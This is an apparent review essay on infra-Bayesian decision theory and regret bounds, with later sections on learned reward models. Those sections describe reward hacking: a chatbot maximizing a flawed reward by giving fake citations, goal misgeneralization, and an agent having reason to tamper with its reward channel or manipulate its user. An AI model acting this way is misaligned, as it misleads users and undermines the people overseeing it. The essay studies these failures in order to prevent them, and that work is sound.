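A Bayesian who makes the best plan in advance never has a reason to change it later, because the plan is still optimal after updating on new evidence. An agent that chooses by the worst case loses this property if it simply updates every distribution in its set. Appel and Kosoy show this with two games in which the agent watches a fair coin land and then says "heads" or "tails", without knowing which game it is playing.

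In the first game, the agent earns 1 if it names the side that came up and 0 otherwise. In the second, it earns 0.5 after tails, whatever it says. After heads, it earns 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads". Saying "tails" after tails is best in the first game and makes no difference in the second, so only the answer after heads is in doubt.

| Plan | First game | Second game | Guaranteed |
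|---|---|---|---|
| Say "tails" after heads | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| Say "heads" after heads | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Before the flip, the agent should plan to say "tails" however the coin lands. Suppose it lands heads. This was equally likely in both games, so ordinary updating doesn't change how plausible each game is. Saying "heads" now earns 1 in the first game and 0 in the second, while saying "tails" earns 0 in the first and 1 in the second. Both answers guarantee 0, so the agent no longer has a reason to follow its plan.

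The agent lost track of the reward it would have collected if the coin had landed tails. That branch was worth 0.5 in the first game and 0.25 in the second, once the agent multiplies each reward by the branch's probability of one half. The infra-Bayesian update rule keeps these amounts. After an observation E, the guaranteed value of an action is the minimum, over all distributions in the set, of

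P(E) × (expected reward after E) + (expected reward from branches without E).

In the example, "tails" gives 0 + 0.5 in the first game and 0.5 + 0.25 in the second, so it guarantees 0.5. "Heads" gives 0.5 + 0.5 and 0 + 0.25, so it guarantees only 0.25. These are the same numbers as before the flip, so the agent sticks to its plan.

Each distribution in the set becomes a measure, scaled down by the probability the distribution gave to the observation, paired with a number for the reward in branches that did not happen. Both parts are necessary. If one distribution gave the observation a probability of 50% and another gave it 1%, scaling shrinks the second one's remaining reward to almost nothing. Without the stored number, the second distribution would always look like the worst case, although the observation is evidence against it. Kosoy and Appel call a suitable set of such pairs an infradistribution.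 *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* notes that the rule is equivalent to one Gilboa and Schmeidler had already described in different mathematical language.

To stay consistent, an infra-Bayesian agent needs its reward function and its plan for the other branches before it can calculate the stored number. Its updates therefore depend on its goals, whereas a Bayesian can update without knowing what the evidence will be used for.

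### Predictors that react to the agent's policy

In Newcomb's problem, an agent can take both a transparent box containing $1,000 and an opaque box, or only the opaque one. A perfect predictor has already put $1 million in the opaque box if it predicted that the agent would take only that box, and has otherwise left it empty. This environment responds to what the agent's policy would do next, whereas an ordinary environment responds only to what the agent has done so far.

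Appel and Kosoy first represented the problem with the "Nirvana trick". The hypothesis contains one environment for each prediction, and an agent that proves a prediction wrong receives infinite reward. If the agent takes only the opaque box, it gets $1 million in the environment where the predictor expected this and infinite reward in the other, so it is guaranteed $1 million. If it takes both boxes, it is guaranteed only $1,000, which it gets in the environment where the predictor expected that choice. The agent therefore takes one box, because planning for the worst case makes it behave as if the predictor were always right.

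Gelb's *Formalizing Newcombian problems with fuzzy infra-Bayesianism* replaces infinite reward with a contradiction. The environment's state records the predicted policy, and if the agent departs from that policy, that branch of the future disappears along with its probability. Gelb counts losses instead of rewards, so a branch that has disappeared adds no loss and can't make the worst case worse.

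Her paper compares the result with two standard theories. Causal decision theory considers only what an action causes, while evidential decision theory also counts what the action is evidence for. One test is XOR blackmail, in which a house has a 1% chance of termites, which would cause $1 million in damage. A predictor that knows whether there are termites sends the owner a letter demanding $1,000 only if either there are no termites and the owner will pay, or there are termites and the owner won't pay. Another test is counterfactual mugging, in which a predictor flips a coin. It asks the agent for $100 after heads, and after tails it gives the agent $10,000 if the agent would have paid after heads. The table gives the average result of each theory's policy.

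| Problem | Causal | Evidential | Infra-Bayesian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | $1,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| XOR blackmail | −$10,000 | −$10,990 | −$10,000 |
| Counterfactual mugging | $0 | $0 | $4,950 |

The infra-Bayesian agent pays in the last problem because its update rule still counts the $10,000 from the branch that did not happen.

Infra-Bayesianism fails in one version of Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes. The predictor fills the second box only if the agent would leave the $1,000 behind on seeing that box full. An agent with the right policy may still face an environment where the predictor has wrongly predicted that it would take both boxes, and so has left the second box empty. The agent can't disprove this prediction because it never sees the box full. The missing condition, which Gelb calls pseudocausality, fails when a bad policy differs from the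 best one only in situations that never occur under the bad policy.

A little noise fixes this over many rounds. Suppose the predictor fills the box by mistake 1% of the time. Each time it does, an agent that declines the $1,000 contradicts the false prediction. After 500 rounds, the environment that keeps misjudging the agent retains only 0.7% of its original probability. Kosoy leans towards thinking that nobody should expect success without noise, since a learner has to drop its hypothesis when it observes something the hypothesis rules out.

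Some readers suspect that the contradiction rule assumes the answer, since a modeller could remove wrong predictions by hand without infra-Bayesianism. Kosoy answers that the test is whether an agent can learn to do well. Ordinary reinforcement learning succeeds in the original Newcomb's problem if the agent plays it repeatedly, but it fails in some other repeated games of this kind. An agent with low infra-Bayesian regret provably succeeds whenever pseudocausality holds. A reader of *Infra-Bayesianism distillation* asked why not combine Bayesian beliefs with updateless decision theory, which also chooses a whole policy in advance. The reply was that nonrealizability is the main reason for the new theory. That seems right, since updateless choice alone doesn't help an agent whose prior excludes the real world.

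### Is worst-case choice too pessimistic?

People don't choose policies by their worst-case outcomes. Someone might have a stroke in the next few seconds, but it would be odd to plan the day around it. Kosoy responds to this objection that an infra-Bayesian agent has many hypotheses, and one of them can put an upper limit on the chance of a stroke. The agent learns that this hypothesis holds and plans accordingly. It assumes the worst only about matters that none of its hypotheses can settle.

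Hopeless hypotheses also tend not to affect the agent's choice. Suppose an agent gives 95% weight to a normal game, in which option A guarantees 0.6 and option B guarantees 0.5, and 5% to the hypothesis that anything might happen, including a meteor strike. The second hypothesis guarantees 0 for both options, so the weighted values are 0.57 and 0.475, and the agent picks A, as it would have done without the meteor. But this works only if the meteor strike is in a separate hypothesis. If a single hypothesis leaves open whether the meteor comes, the agent acts as though it will, and prefers whatever still has some value if it does, such as saying goodbye to its friends.

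The agent could instead minimize its largest possible regret, which is a less pessimistic rule. In the coin example, it would bet on heads two thirds of the time and never fall more than 0.13 short of the best choice for the true chance. Joe Halpern and Samantha Leung have proposed a weighted version of this rule. According to a reply to a reader of *Formalizing Newcombian problems with fuzzy infra-Bayesianism*, such rules don't combine well with learning, because low regret against an adversary would take an impractical amount of data in Markov decision processes. Choosing by the best case would give no guarantee, whereas the worst case is a lower bound on the agent's reward if the true environment is in the set.

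These replies show that the theory need not be absurdly pessimistic. How pessimistic an agent is depends on whether its prior contains narrow hypotheses that are true. If the coin's chance of heads is always 0.7 and the agent's only hypothesis is the range from 0.4 to 0.7, it will earn 0.5 per flip forever when it could have earned 0.7.

### Is the theory worth building on?

The former MATS scholar also questioned the wider project, arguing that the first AI systems able to threaten humanity will be collections of heuristics that only loosely resemble an ideal agent. Napoleon had goals and revised his beliefs, but knowing the difference between Bayesian and infra-Bayesian choice would not have helped British generals predict his movements. Kosoy expects that understanding the ideal better will give useful insight into systems that approximate it. She also hopes that people will build advanced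 AI on principles they understand. The former scholar doubted that such AI would arrive before AI produced by opaque training.

The same critic found many definitions and conjectures but very few proved properties that infra-Bayesian agents have and AIXI lacks. The theory also leaves traps and computing costs largely untouched. The advice to new researchers was to work on nonrealizability independently before reading the existing theory, which by Kosoy's reckoning only three people fully understood. (The critic's gravest objection concerned infra-Bayesian physicalism, a later extension that can't treat anything as worse than nothing.)

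Kosoy accepted that there was not yet strong evidence that the framework would be especially fruitful. She regards traps as a separate problem. Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent also acts on the worst case over a set of models, but their theorems use pessimism to avoid traps and assume that the set includes the true model. Infra-Bayesianism does roughly the reverse, using pessimism to cope without the true model and assuming that there are no traps. An agent in the real world would need both kinds of protection, and nobody has yet combined them in one theorem. The criticism that the framework has too few results has weakened since 2023, because researchers have proved regret bounds for several classes of infra-Bayesian hypotheses. Gelb's introduction has also made the theory easier to check, and Appel and Kosoy now recommend it over their own.

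### Rival approaches

Simplicity priors may cope with nonrealizability better than Bayesian priors in general. Suppose every second digit of a sequence is 0 and the others follow no computable rule. No hypothesis in the Solomonoff prior describes the whole sequence, yet Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane proved that a version of Solomonoff's method eventually predicts the zeros with near certainty. Their theorem doesn't apply if every second digit is instead 0 with 80% probability, and *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* listed the extension to random patterns as an open problem in 2023. It also called for results about agents that act and about priors with limited computing power. Acting may be harder than predicting, because an agent can keep making sacrifices for a promised reward that never comes.

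Agnostic reinforcement learning accepts that every hypothesis is wrong and compares the agent with the one closest to the truth. The hoped-for bound has the form

regret over T steps ≤ (a term that grows more slowly than T) + C · D · T,

where D is the distance between the true environment and the nearest hypothesis, and C is a constant. If C is 1 and D is 0.02, the agent may lose 0.02 per step forever. The difficulty lies in choosing the distance. If it counts every wrong prediction, a warehouse robot that can't predict the sunlight on the floor may be far from the truth, even though the sunlight has no bearing on its work. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can leave the sunlight open. Zanette and colleagues proved a bound of the agnostic kind for hypotheses about how much reward each action leads to, which avoids part of this difficulty.

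Kosoy adds that a Bayes-optimal agent doesn't automatically satisfy an agnostic bound. But one can turn each ordinary hypothesis into an infra-Bayesian one that guarantees less reward the further the true environment is from the original hypothesis. Learning these new hypotheses is equivalent to agnostic learning of the original ones, so the two approaches are compatible. She doesn't see how to get her results on Newcomb-like problems from any of the competing approaches.

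Scott Garrabrant's logical induction assigns probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has proved or refuted. It works like a betting market, and its central guarantee is that no efficiently computable betting strategy can make unlimited profits from its probabilities while risking a limited amount. This guarantee doesn't depend on having a true hypothesis. Kosoy lists four shortcomings for her purposes: the guarantee concerns beliefs, not success in reaching goals; it holds only in the limit, without useful convergence rates; the theory takes little account of how much computation is needed; and the method doesn't use what it learns to improve its own learning.

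The first of these gaps has since narrowed. *New paper infra-Bayesian decision estimation theory* (2025) announced a general theory of regret for infra-Bayesian hypotheses, with Appel as first author. The algorithm behind its upper bound forms beliefs much as a logical inductor does, then chooses actions based on them.

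## Proving regret bounds when each hypothesis is a set of models

Infra-Bayesian regret compares an agent with a rival that knows the true hypothesis and nothing more. If V is the highest expected reward per round that any action guarantees under the true hypothesis, the agent's regret over T rounds is

regret = T · V − (the agent's expected total reward).

Suppose a courier company chooses each day between the motorway and the back roads. Under the true hypothesis, a van arrives on time with probability at least 0.6 on the motorway and at least 0.5 on the back roads. The best guarantee is 600 on-time days in 1,000. If the van is on time on 650 days, the company's infra-Bayesian regret is −50. If the back roads would have given 900 on-time days, its ordinary regret is 250. Infra-Bayesian regret doesn't include this shortfall because the hypothesis guarantees only 500 on-time days on the back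 roads.

More than one of the company's hypotheses may be true. If it also considers the hypothesis that the back roads are at least 85% reliable, and this is true, then low regret against every hypothesis requires about 850 punctual days. The best true hypothesis in the class therefore sets the standard.

Measuring regret against the best choice in hindsight would be more demanding, but Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, point to a family of environments in which such regret must grow exponentially with episode length. That result does not apply to the weaker measure.

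### Bandits with partly predictable outcomes

The simplest setting is a bandit problem in which each action allows a set of outcome distributions. *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024) gives the example of a city that resets its traffic lights every day to reduce waiting times. Residents of one district drive either to the beach or to the cinema. Their expected total trips are constant but unknown, while the split depends on the weather, the films and the lights. Each hypothesis specifies the expected total but not the split.

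Ordinary bandit theory doesn't apply, because the same traffic light settings can have different average results on different days. Adversarial bandit theory allows such changes, but with infinitely many possible settings it requires the reward to depend on the setting in some regular way. This requirement may not hold, because drivers might abruptly change their habits when a red light exceeds a certain length.

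Kosoy's algorithm picks the hypothesis with the highest guaranteed value among those that fit the data so far. It repeats the best action for that hypothesis until the average outcome lets it substantially narrow the set of remaining hypotheses, then picks again.

Apart from logarithmic factors and a smaller term, the regret is at most of order

R · (1/s) · Z² · W^(5/6) · √T.

Z is the dimension of the hypothesis space, and W is the number of independent equations that each hypothesis imposes on the average outcome. The number of actions doesn't appear in the bound, so it can be infinite. R is a kind of condition number, which is large when the equations respond very unevenly to changes in the hypothesis.

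The last quantity, s, is the sine of an angle. The equations define a flat surface that cuts through the space of possible average outcomes, and s is small when this surface only grazes the edge of that space. A small error in the hypothesis can then greatly change which outcomes it allows. For example, a line that passes 0.999 from the centre of a circle of radius 1 cuts a chord about 0.09 long. Moving the line inwards by 0.01 makes the chord more than three times as long. Kosoy proves that any bound of this form must depend on both R and s.

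The restriction to equations also matters because many natural hypotheses are inequalities, such as "this action succeeds at least 60% of the time", and some families of inequalities are very hard to learn. In one 21-dimensional family, regret must grow at least in proportion to T^0.9, and the exponent approaches 1 as the dimension increases. The agent also needs to observe more than its reward. If a single-number reward were the only feedback, an equation could only fix its average completely or leave it unconstrained.

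### What an action costs and what it teaches

Appel and Kosoy replace this linear structure with arbitrary classes of hypotheses. One of their examples is a household robot that can predict its own movements and those of objects with ordinary probabilities, but can only describe people's behaviour with a set of distributions. People may also react to what the robot did earlier.

Their main tool is the decision-estimation coefficient, which *The Statistical Complexity of Interactive Decision Making* introduced for ordinary hypotheses. A learner can afford an action that might earn too little if the result would teach it enough. The coefficient measures how well the learner can balance these two considerations in the worst case. Given the learner's current belief B, one version of it is

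min over p, max over M, of [V(M) − r(p, B) − γ · D(p, B, M)].

Here p is a random mix of actions, V(M) is the best guaranteed value under hypothesis M, and r(p, B) is the learner's expected reward from p. D measures how strongly the expected observations would contradict M, and γ sets the value of information relative to reward.

Suppose slot machine A pays one coin with probability 0.6. The learner believes that machine B pays with probability 0.5, but its class also contains the hypothesis that B pays with probability at least 0.9. If the learner always plays A, it falls 0.3 short under the second hypothesis and never finds out. If it plays B a fraction p of the time, the shortfall under the second hypothesis is 0.3 + 0.1p, but the observations offset about 0.106γp of it. With γ = 10, this leaves roughly 0.3 − 0.96p. Under the learner's current belief, playing B loses 0.1p. The two expressions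 are equal at p = 0.28, which gives a coefficient of 0.028. The learner therefore tries B in 28% of rounds, however small a prior weight the second hypothesis has, whereas a Bayes-optimal agent might never try it.

The distance D is measured in only one direction, from the learner's belief to a hypothesis. If the learner believes that a coin is fair, nothing it expects to see would contradict the hypothesis that the chance of heads is between 0.4 and 0.7. The distance from this belief to the hypothesis is therefore zero, even though the hypothesis also allows coins that aren't fair.

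The learner forms its beliefs by running an imaginary betting market. Each hypothesis has a bettor who makes money if the hypothesis is true and the market odds contradict it. Another bettor, the pessimist, makes money when the market overestimates the reward. The algorithm sets the odds so that the bettors' total wealth stays constant. A bettor who kept winning would eventually have more than that total, so the market can't keep contradicting a true hypothesis or overestimating the reward.

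The pessimist is necessary because a forecast can be consistent with a true hypothesis and still overestimate the reward. Suppose an action earns 0.8, and the true hypothesis is that it earns at least 0.7. A forecast of 0.9 is consistent with this hypothesis, but a learner that relied on it would keep overestimating the action's reward.

Appel and Kosoy prove that total regret is at most 2T times the coefficient, plus terms for errors in the learner's beliefs. The coefficient uses the best γ for a given level of estimation error. That error depends only on the logarithm of the number of hypotheses. For linear bandits, the theorem improves Kosoy's factor of Z² to Z.

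The theorems have explicit constants, so one can calculate a bound, for example for 1,000 hypotheses in a two-dimensional space, with one equation each, rewards between 0 and 1, and the most favourable geometry (R = 1 and s = 1).

| Rounds | Time at one round per second | Bound on regret per round |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 12 days | 1.93 |
| 100 million | 3.2 years | 0.29 |
| 10 billion | 317 years | 0.04 |

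The first bound is vacuous because it exceeds 1. Most of the looseness comes from the constant factors in the bound on the coefficient. The size of the class matters less, since going from a thousand hypotheses to a million raises the last bound only from 0.040 to 0.046.

The coefficient also helps determine which classes an agent can learn. If it shrinks like some power of the estimation error, and the learner can form accurate enough beliefs, regret grows like T raised to a power below 1. If it shrinks more slowly than every such power, no algorithm can achieve that rate of growth. The upper and lower bounds on regret can still differ. When the coefficient shrinks like the square root of the error, for example, the upper bound grows like T^(3/4) and the lower bound like T^(1/2).

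### From single decisions to episodes

A bandit problem has no lasting state, but Appel and Kosoy also cover reinforcement learning in episodes. They use robust Markov decision processes, in which each state and action allow a whole set of distributions over the next state and reward. An entire episode counts as one round, and the agent's "action" is its policy for that episode. With H steps per episode, S states, A actions and T episodes, regret is at most of order

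H · √(S³AT),

apart from logarithmic factors, if the guaranteed total reward for an episode is at most 1.

For ten steps, ten states and four actions, and ignoring constants, this bound becomes informative only after 400,000 episodes, and it guarantees a regret per episode of at most 0.1 only after 40 million. An earlier bound, which grows like T^(2/3), is tighter for the first 40 million episodes in this example but looser after that.

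In this setting, the resets between episodes keep traps from doing lasting harm. Robust bounds with useful rates for a single long run are still missing, and so are robust bounds for environments with lasting traps.

### Fast algorithms and where they stop

Neither Kosoy's 2024 bound nor the general theory came with an efficient algorithm. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, October 2026) gives the first one, a polynomial-time learner with regret of order √T, up to logarithmic factors. It applies when the possible actions and the possible outcomes each form a ball, the reward is linear, and each hypothesis is a set of linear equations. No algorithm can improve on √T by more than logarithmic factors.

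The first version of the algorithm repeats each action for a block of n rounds and records which average outcomes it has learned to expect. Only a few blocks contain surprises, and each adds at most about n to the regret. In each of the other blocks, random noise adds about √n. Over T rounds, the total is roughly n + T/√n, which is smallest when n is about T^(2/3). The improved version ends a block as soon as its outcomes become surprising enough. Over a million rounds, this reduces the term that grows with T from about 10,000 to 1,000, ignoring other factors.

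Kosoy and Pathak proved the T^(2/3) bound and the hardness results mostly by themselves, and the AI model GPT-6 Astra then used their notes to improve the bound to √T. An AI has therefore already strengthened one of the agenda's theorems, though people had framed the problem first.

Small changes to the setting make the problem NP-hard, such as replacing the ball of outcomes with a simplex (the shape formed by all probability distributions over a finite list) or the ball of actions with a general flat-sided region. A simplex is the natural description of outcomes in many problems, such as predicting which of several symptoms a patient will have. With either change, even planning, which means finding the best action given the true hypothesis, is intractable. Kosoy and Pathak also construct a case in which planning is easy and learning is still hard, so a language that makes planning fast,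 one of the aims of Kosoy's search for a better prior, would not be enough by itself to make learning fast.

It is not known whether any polynomial-time algorithm achieves √T regret for episodic robust reinforcement learning in general. Such an algorithm is known for games in which the agent can see its opponent's actions, but an agent dealing with people or markets can rarely observe all of their actions.

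Practical experiments have only begun. In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) built a small infra-Bayesian agent for problems without lasting states. The agent stores only the corner points of its set of beliefs, which is enough because the update rule never creates new corners. In a test with Knightian uncertainty, its worst-case regret was lower than that of classical agents. This shows that the update rule can run on a computer, but provides little evidence about large environments.

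### Predictions that give several answers

*Ambiguous Online Learning* studies a simpler problem, where the learner makes predictions and has no reward to maximize. A hypothesis gives a set of allowed labels for each input, without probabilities. For example, the laws of physics limit how far a parked car can move in the next second, but they don't determine whether the driver will press the pedal. The learner also answers with a set of labels. It makes a mistake if its answer leaves out the label that occurs or includes a label that the true hypothesis rules out. The second condition stops the learner from always listing every label.

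Suppose a factory has many machines, and exactly one never fails. The others may work or fail each time they run. Each round, the learner sees which machine is about to run and answers either "works" or "works or fails". The learner makes a mistake if it answers "works or fails" for the reliable machine, or "works" for any other machine that then fails.

A sensible learner answers "works or fails" for the first 100 runs of each machine, then switches to "works" if the machine has never failed. It makes at most 100 mistakes on the reliable machine. It makes at most one on any other machine, because the first failure reveals that the machine is unreliable. To cause that mistake, a machine must first run 100 times without failing. Fewer than 100 machines can do this in 10,000 rounds, so the total stays below 200. Kosoy's lower bound shows that every deterministic learner can be forced into at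 least 100 mistakes here. The number of mistakes therefore grows like √N, where N is the number of rounds.

Ambiguity can lead to many more mistakes, even in a finite class. With ordinary rules that give one label each, a learner that follows the majority of the remaining rules can find the right one among 1,000 with at most nine mistakes. With 1,000 machines and a million rounds, an adversary can cause 999 mistakes, because seeing a machine work again gives the learner almost no information about whether it could fail. *Ambiguous Online Learning* proves an exact link with "apple tasting", an older problem in which the learner finds out whether an apple is bad only if it takes a bite.

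These theorems assume that the class contains the true hypothesis and that this hypothesis holds without exception. Kosoy's first attempts to relax this assumption suggested that the classical methods do not carry over. Versions in which a hypothesis gives sets of probability distributions are also left for future work.

### When the environment contains another learner

Two learners can't in general have exact models of each other, but in a zero-sum game they don't need them. Suppose the value of a game to Alice is 0.2 coins per round, meaning that she can secure that average by mixing her moves correctly and Bob can stop her from getting more. Neither knows the payoffs at first. Each uses hypotheses that describe the payoffs but make no assumptions about the other player's moves. Kosoy shows that this setting is a special case of imprecise bandits.

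If both players have regret of at most 300 over 10,000 rounds, Alice earns at least 2,000 − 300 = 1,700 coins and Bob loses at most 2,000 + 300 = 2,300. Alice's average payoff per round is therefore between 0.17 and 0.23 coins. It approaches the equilibrium level of 0.2 as the regret per round shrinks, though the players' strategies may keep changing.

The argument fails when both players can gain. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, suppose each player earns 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector earns 3 and leaves the other with 0. If an agent's hypotheses don't restrict the other player's moves, the most it can guarantee itself is 1, by defecting. Two agents that always defect then have no regret, although mutual cooperation would have doubled their reward. To do better, an agent needs hypotheses about how the other will respond, and whether these are true depends on what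 the other agent is learning at the same time.

Hanna Gabor's *Infra-Bayesian haggling* (2024), which expands on a draft by Kosoy, proposes a way for infra-Bayesian agents to cooperate. Each agent has a finite list of hypotheses about how the other agent responds. It picks the one with the highest guaranteed reward among those that fit the history. It follows the best policy for that hypothesis until the other agent's moves contradict it, then picks again.

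In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both agents start by defecting, because the most attractive hypothesis is that the other will cooperate anyway. When this turns out to be false, they try hypotheses in which they exploit the other most of the time, and then less ambitious ones, until the game can satisfy both agents' demands.

The agents must still start cooperating at the same moment. Gabor arranges this with "password" hypotheses, such as "if I play this sequence of moves, the other will cooperate for as long as I do". An agent that finishes its password while the other is in the middle of one sees the wrong response and tries another password. With two possible moves, there are about two million passwords of up to 20 moves, but only about 400 combinations of the two agents' positions in their passwords. If the passwords vary enough in length, the agents will probably finish together before they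 run out of passwords.

That last step is a conjecture, but Gabor proves that if one of an agent's hypotheses is true, the agent's long-run reward is at least the best reward that the hypothesis guarantees. The proof covers a single long run but gives no useful rate, and it requires that the agent can always return to the starting state under each hypothesis. An opponent that never forgives a defection breaks this condition. The proof also excludes probabilistic hypotheses, because the agent must be able to tell for certain when a hypothesis is false.

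Even in theory, haggling doesn't always lead to cooperation. If one agent lowers its demands much faster than the other, Gabor expects that one of them may settle for the payoff it can guarantee alone, which in the Prisoner's Dilemma leaves both defecting. With three players, two can lock in a deal before the third can join. The players may also stop at an outcome that could be improved for one of them without making anyone else worse off.

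In her review of *Infra-Bayesian haggling*, Kosoy calls the argument "pretty informal" and says that there is not yet even a rigorous conjecture. She still thinks the idea may be key to a theory of several agents, which she says must cover the relation between an AI and its user. Haggling wouldn't necessarily favour the user. The side that runs out of ambitious hypotheses first is likely to settle for less, so an efficient bargain could still give the AI most of what it wants at the user's expense.

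## Giving the agent the right goal

The regret bounds so far take the reward as given, so they don't protect people if the reward leaves out something people care about. Nobody can write down a complete reward for a general-purpose assistant, so developers usually train a reward model to predict how people would judge the assistant's outputs.

### Low error, high regret

Suppose a medical chatbot can give 1,000 kinds of answer, all equally common in the training data. The true values of 999 kinds are spread evenly between 0.2 and 0.8, and the reward model scores them perfectly. The last kind cites studies that don't exist. Its true value is 0, but the raters never checked the citations, so the reward model scores it 1. The reward model is wrong on 0.1% of its training distribution, and its average error is 0.001. But a chatbot that maximizes the score gives fake citations every time. Its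 answers are worth 0 when they could have been worth 0.8, which is the highest possible regret.

*The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, 2024) proves that a reward model can have a low average error on its training distribution and still make a bad policy optimal. If a bad policy stays within situations that make up less than a fraction ε of that distribution, some reward model makes the policy optimal with an average error below ε, relative to the range of the true reward. If there are more than 1/ε bad policies and no two of them share a situation, every training distribution allows this for at least one of them. For an ε of 0.001, 1,001 such policies are enough, which doesn't seem many for a system that can write any text.

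Fluri and colleagues also prove that a low enough error guarantees low regret if the training data cover everything the agent might do. If every combination of situation and action has a probability of at least m, an average error of ε means the error in any one combination is at most ε/m. Regret per step is then at most 2ε/m. But with a million equally common combinations, guaranteeing regret of at most 0.02 this way requires an average error of at most one hundred-millionth.

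The usual penalty on KL divergence from the original model can limit such failures. With a penalty of strength β, the best policy multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(score/β) and rescales the results to sum to 1. In the example, fake citations appear in 4% of answers at β = 0.1, 40% at β = 0.05 and 99.8% at β = 0.02.

A strong penalty works here because the error is modest, but rarer errors can be larger without raising the average. Giving a score of 1,000 to an answer with an original probability of one in a million adds only 0.001 to the average error. Even at β = 50, which would remove nearly all the benefit of training, the chatbot would give that answer 99.8% of the time. Capping the scores would prevent this extreme case, but Fluri and colleagues prove that, under such penalties, regret can still be high even when the error is low. Cohen and colleagues found a further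 weakness when the original model is a learned imitation of a trusted person.

### Bounds that allow for optimization

Later work tries to bound the regret of the policy that a learned reward produces. *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (2026) does this for neural reward models that must learn which features of an answer matter, whereas earlier theory typically assumed the features were known. Its analysis covers a simple case in which the reward depends on a single unknown combination of the inputs.

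*Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) bounds regret by the error in the agent's estimates of long-run value, multiplied by a constant. The constant grows with the horizon and with the mismatch between the situations in the data and those the optimal policy would encounter. For example, suppose there are ten actions, the discount factor γ is 0.99, long-run values go up to 100 and the penalty strength is 0.1. Suppose also that the optimal policy encounters some situations 100 times as often as they appear in the data, and gives every action a probability of at least 0.001. The constant is then 100 million, so the bound guarantees regret below 1 only if the average error is below 10⁻⁸. The minimum probability is also a problem for safety, because it means the "optimal" policy must sometimes take even disastrous actions.

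Another remedy is to retrain the reward model as the agent's behaviour changes. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives more weight to training examples that the current policy would produce more often than the policy that generated them. If fake citations rose from 0.1% of answers to 50%, each example of them would count about 500 times as much. This helps only if the data contain such examples and raters label them correctly, which requires checking the citations.

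*Correlated Proxies* (2024) assumes only that the learned reward, or proxy, has a correlation r with the true reward under a trusted reference policy. It measures a new policy's distance from the reference by χ², the average squared ratio of new to old frequencies, minus 1. With gains over the reference policy measured in standard deviations,

true gain ≥ [proxy gain − √((1 − r²) · χ²)] / r.

In the chatbot example, r is about 0.98. A chatbot that picks at random from the better-scoring half of the answers has a χ² of 1. The bound guarantees that it improves the true average by at least 0.12, and the actual improvement is about 0.15. A chatbot that always gives fake citations has a χ² of 999, so the bound guarantees no improvement. Its KL divergence is only 6.9 nats, which helps explain why a KL penalty is easier to overcome.

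In experiments on several standard examples of reward hacking, limiting how far the agent's visited states and actions moved from the reference gave higher true reward in every environment. However, someone still has to estimate r, which requires knowing the true reward in a sample of cases. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) trains the agent to do well under the worst-case true reward with the assumed correlation, so it also depends on that estimate.

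How much a proxy can be optimized before it fails depends on how often it makes very large errors. If errors and true values are independent and follow the same bell curve, half of the top-scoring option's advantage comes, on average, from its true value, so searching harder helps. If large errors are much more common than large true values, the highest scores come almost entirely from error. Maier and colleagues describe mathematical results in which further optimization then becomes useless or harmful. They argue that harm is a plausible default for general-purpose AI, and that developers should limit optimization because nobody can tell in advance where it will stop helping. The theorems cover only particular families of distributions, so the claim about the default is a judgement, but that point is indeed hard to locate.

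An agent can learn the wrong goal even when its reward is perfect. Suppose an agent earns 1 for reaching the cheese in a maze, and the cheese is in the top corner in 999 of 1,000 training mazes. An agent that always goes to the top corner loses only 0.001 on average, so training may never correct it. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proves that nearly maximizing average reward permits this kind of failure, whereas nearly minimizing the worst expected regret rules it out. Regret is the reward an agent misses compared with the best possible policy, and in the maze where the cheese is elsewhere it is 1, however rarely that maze occurs. The designer must still make sure that the training class contains mazes where reaching the cheese and going to the corner require different actions.

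### Rewards, demonstrations and teaching

An agent can learn what people want in several ways, and Kosoy's 2018 text compares what each one can convey.

A person could send the reward by hand, but to express everything they value, they would have to judge the agent's effects across the whole world. The signal also becomes wrong if someone tampers with the channel or manipulates the person, and an agent that treats the signal as correct has a reason to do both. For a distant goal, the signal may also give the agent almost no information until it has succeeded or failed. Kosoy therefore thinks this method suits limited tasks, such as putting a strawberry on a plate. She treats manipulation as a kind of trap, which an agent can learn to avoid by delegating to an advisor.

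The AI could instead infer what a person wants by watching what they do. This avoids the need for a signal, but people can only demonstrate preferences that they are able to satisfy. Kosoy imagines someone who could play Garry Kasparov, the former world chess champion, for a $100 stake, but declines because they would lose. An AI that could beat Kasparov can't tell from this whether the person would like it to play for them, because someone who disliked chess or didn't want the money would also decline. This makes it hard to prove that an AI can both learn someone's preferences from demonstrations and satisfy them much better than the person could.

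A reward signal avoids this limit because checking a solution is often much easier than finding one. Suppose the task is to match the nodes of two networks so that their connections agree. With 20 nodes, there are about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ possible matchings, but a person can check one by comparing 190 pairs of nodes. Someone who can't find the matching, and so can't demonstrate the task, can still recognize a correct answer and reward it.

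Kosoy's "learning by teaching" uses this difference. A human operator acts in the world while a human advisor gives advice. The AI can watch them both or take the place of either one. If it isn't sure what the operator wants, it can offer answers to several possible versions of the task and see which answer the operator uses. Once it has learned the task, it can do it alone.

Advice can also manipulate the operator, so the AI must learn from the human advisor what kinds of advice are safe. This protection makes sense, but the operator's acceptance of an answer is good evidence only when they can check it. A person can check a matching of 20 nodes completely but might accept a persuasive economic plan for the wrong reasons.

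In a later scheme, dialogic reinforcement learning, the AI and the user communicate so that the AI can approach the best result given what the user knows. If the user is unsure what they value, the AI has a reason to help them learn more about their values, but not to change those values.

### Doing no worse than the user

A regret bound can be too loose to protect the user while the AI is still learning. If the best possible result is 0.9 and the user would achieve 0.7 alone, an AI with a regret bound of 0.3 might achieve only 0.6. The Hippocratic principle, which Kosoy proposed in 2021, requires that the AI do no worse than the user would alone, judged by the user's own beliefs. A user can run such an AI without expecting to wish they had spent longer designing it.

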